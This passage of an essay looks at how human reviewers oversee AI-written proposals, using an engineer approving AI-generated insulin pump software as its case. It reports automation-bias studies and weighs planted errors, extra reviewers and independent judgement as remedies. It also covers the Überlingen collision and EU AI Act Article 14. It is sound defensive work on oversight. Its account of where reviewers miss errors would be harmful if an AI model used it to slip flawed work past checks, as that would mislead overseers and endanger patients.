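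Participants used the verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no detectable difference. Most participants looked at the evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies, where people had to follow links to outside sources, only 10–28% did so. Participants with more trust in the AI system relied less on the evidence.

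Everyone in the experiment could open the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much the documents helped. Even with this access, reviewers had a high false-pass rate of 36%. If a proposal is 50% likely to be right, a pass from such a reviewer raises that to only 67%.

### Four remedies and what they cost

An overseer can write down her own answer before she sees the AI system's, so that its suggestion can't shape her first view. Over time, this also gives her a record of who was right when they disagreed, which she needs in order to know how far to trust the system. But each proposal then needs a second full judgement. If that takes three hours and the company gets forty proposals a year, it adds 120 hours of work. Doing it for a random quarter of proposals would take 30 hours but might produce only two or three disagreements a year, too few to learn much from. The method also doesn't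 work for proposals she can't judge without the system's help.

**Seeing the evidence before the recommendation.** In an untimed pilot by Warren and colleagues, people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task to prevent this. An overseer might welcome this behaviour because it makes her judgement nearly independent, though it saves her little work. In the main experiment, 83% of the group without explanations opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% of the other two groups. The extra reading did not make them detectably better at rejecting wrong verdicts.

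**Planting errors.** A colleague can test the reviewers by adding known mistakes to proposals. By the 3/*n* rule, reviewers who caught all of 20 planted errors could still be missing up to about 15% of such errors, and ruling out a miss rate above 1% would take about 300 catches in a row. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before release.

**Adding a second reviewer.** Suppose that reviewers are as accurate as the people in the fact-checking experiment, that their errors are independent, and that a proposal goes ahead only if all of them accept it. For a proposal that starts out 50% likely to be right:

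| Reviewers | Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | Chance that an accepted proposal is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 36% | 67% |
| 2 | 54% | 13% | 81% |
| 3 | 40% | 5% | 90% |
| 7 | 11% | 0.1% | 99% |

Reaching the engineer's 99% this way would take seven reviewers, who together would turn down almost nine in ten good proposals. In practice the gain would be smaller, because reviewers who read the same persuasive argument tend to make the same mistake. She can make shared mistakes less likely by hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second, and by choosing a second reviewer from another field.

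Planted errors are probably the best place to start, because the engineer can use them to measure how well the other remedies work for her own team. For example, she could have reviewers record their own judgement first on half of the proposals, then compare how many planted errors they catch in each half. This would take time, because she would need about 120 planted errors in each half to have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 64% caught to 80%.

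### When pilots must obey a machine

A stricter rule would be to follow the machine every time, as airline pilots do in one situation. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were both flying at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs what happened. A single controller in Zurich was working at two screens ten feet apart. Because of maintenance, he had no visual warning of conflicts and no working telephone.

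Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the advisory to climb, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

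If the 757 had ignored its advisory and stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The German investigators concluded that the planes would also have missed each other if both crews had followed their advisories. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the 757's crew followed its advisory. Each crew did what its training required. The Tupolev's manual put the controller's instructions first, while the 757 operator's manual clearly required the crew to follow the advisory. The system's guide for pilots called it a backup to air traffic control, which could be read as supporting either rule.

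A year and a half earlier, two Japanese airliners had nearly collided for the same reason, and one of them swerved, seriously injuring nine people. In October 2002 the German investigators asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to give the advisory priority over the controller's instructions. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, ICAO did so in November 2003.

The rule suits this machine for several reasons. Its only task is to keep aircraft apart by having them climb or descend. Aviation authorities in the US, Europe and Japan had evaluated it in operation, and its designers had revised its logic in response. The computers on the two aircraft also coordinate, so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend, which protects them only if both comply. Finally, the crews have no time for discussion, because at that height the advisory comes 35 seconds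 before the closest approach, and a crew should be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute within five seconds.

Another reason the investigators gave is that the system issues this advisory only when other ways of keeping the aircraft apart, such as the controller's instructions, have failed or aren't working well enough. So an advisory that contradicts the controller is already a sign that something has gone wrong on the ground. In most other settings, a disagreement between a person and a machine is some evidence against both.

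The rule doesn't cover the milder warning of nearby traffic that the machine gives about 13 seconds before the advisory. Pilots are not supposed to manoeuvre in response to that warning, because the display isn't precise enough and the other crew wouldn't be coordinating with them.

Hardly any of this applies to the rule management wants, which would let future versions of the pump's software be released without the engineer's signature. Those versions could change almost anything, nobody has tested them yet, and she has weeks to think. More of it applies to the pump's alarm. A patient who hears the alarm should eat some sugar at once and consider afterwards whether the sensor was wrong, because delay could be dangerous and an unneeded snack does little harm.

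### What European law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee their use effectively (the text is reprinted in Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*). As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. For certain systems that identify people, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although governments can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work.

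These duties do not apply yet. According to Cooley (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

The second date is more likely to apply to an insulin pump, if its dosing software counts as high-risk AI. The company would have to keep checking the rules, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the Commission limit some duties where product law already gives equal protection, and the Commission has separately proposed changing how the Act treats medical devices. In any case, Article 14 is about overseeing a system in use, so it would cover version 5 inside a pump but probably not the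 engineer's decision to accept the AI-written code.

Critics doubt that such duties achieve much. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reports the objection that having a person nominally in charge can legitimise a flawed system. It also notes the irony that companies appoint people to supervise AI systems, many of which were built to outperform them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that overseers can be responsible for preventing harm without any real power to do so. A company could also formally meet the requirement on automation bias by showing its staff a slide about it.

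Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be in control of her actions, and want to reduce the risk. The engineer can therefore ask whether management can release version 5 over her refusal, whether she has enough time for the review or is approving the last proposal of the day at seven in the evening, and whether her bonus depends on the number of releases.

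Langer and colleagues discuss testing oversight directly by having overseers monitor a system for a while and checking whether they catch its errors. They accept that this is expensive, needs people who know how to run such studies, and that its results may not apply to other workplaces. A checklist is much cheaper, but it can confirm that a stop button exists without showing that anyone would press it in time. They suggest combining the two, with a test when the checklist is inconclusive.

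Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that every important decision should come with a record of what would have changed it. "Accepted because the sensor and the blood tests never differed by more than 0.5 mmol/l; I would have refused at 1" gives another person something to check, whereas "Reviewed, looks fine" could be a rubber stamp. The other person can also change a detail of the case, predict the decision from the record, and see whether the prediction is correct. A careless reviewer could still invent a condition after deciding, but it may fail this check. Lumbroso says his examples illustrate the idea and aren't controlled evidence for it.

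The engineer can rely on other people to monitor her approvals. Gaube and colleagues recommend separate layers of oversight, in which some people judge individual outputs and others look for patterns over days or weeks. If the engineer had approved all 200 proposals she received, spending about four minutes on each, someone in the second group should notice before she does.

### A rule for the pump

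The rule below covers the dosing software. A rule for changes to menu wording could be shorter. The thresholds for the hospital trial and the release are the ones she worked out earlier. For a trial with volunteers at home, suppose a wrong version would do nine times as much harm as a right one would do good. The threshold is then 90%.

| Part | Rule for accepting version 5 |
|---|---|
| Claim | In adults with type 1 diabetes and healthy kidneys, version 5 keeps blood sugar in the healthy range for longer than version 4, and causes no more than two severe lows a year among 20,000 users. |
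| Required support | A Lean proof of the dose limit for any sixty minutes in a row; a signed check of every physical assumption; measurements of how fast blood sugar falls at the limit; a log of every test, including failures. |
| Who checks | A colleague writes the formal statement without seeing the AI system's version. A diabetes specialist checks the medical premises. A dissenter looks for flaws in the whole case, which contains five planted errors. No copy of the AI system counts as a checker. |
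| Threshold | 20% for the hospital trial, 90% for the home trial, 99% for release. The engineer and the specialist write down their probabilities separately, with what would change them, and the lower one counts. Claims of urgency from the AI system don't lower the threshold without independent evidence. |
| Grounds for refusal | A test is missing from the log; an important premise has no support except the AI system's word; the dissenter misses more than one planted error; a serious objection has no answer; the checkers can't follow the argument. |
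| Trial period | Thirty adults in hospital for one week, starting at a quarter of the dose limit, with a blood test every ten minutes. Then 1,000 adult volunteers at home for ten months. Each stage needs new signatures, and nobody may extend one. |
| Withdrawal | All pumps return to version 4 after one severe low in either trial, or after the third in a year following release. They also return if a premise proves false, or if a part such as the sensor changes before someone has rechecked the case. The engineer, the specialist or the dissenter can order this alone. |

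Version 5 may never pass. Ten months at home without a severe low would only rule out rates above about 73 a year among all users, and the claimed rate is two a year. So the rest of her confidence has to come from the proof, the checks on the assumptions and the design of the alarm. If they don't bring both probabilities to 99%, patients stay on version 4.

The number of severe lows that triggers withdrawal is also a compromise. If version 5 causes an average of two a year, chance alone will produce three or more in about one year in three, and patients will go back to version 4 unnecessarily. Withdrawing only after the fifth would reduce that to about one year in twenty. But if the true rate were 73 a year, five people would have a severe low over about 25 days before the withdrawal, instead of three over about 15 days. A needless return to version 4 mostly means higher blood sugar after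 meals for a while, so she sets the threshold at three. As with the pilots' advisory, whoever receives an order to withdraw carries it out first and discusses it afterwards.
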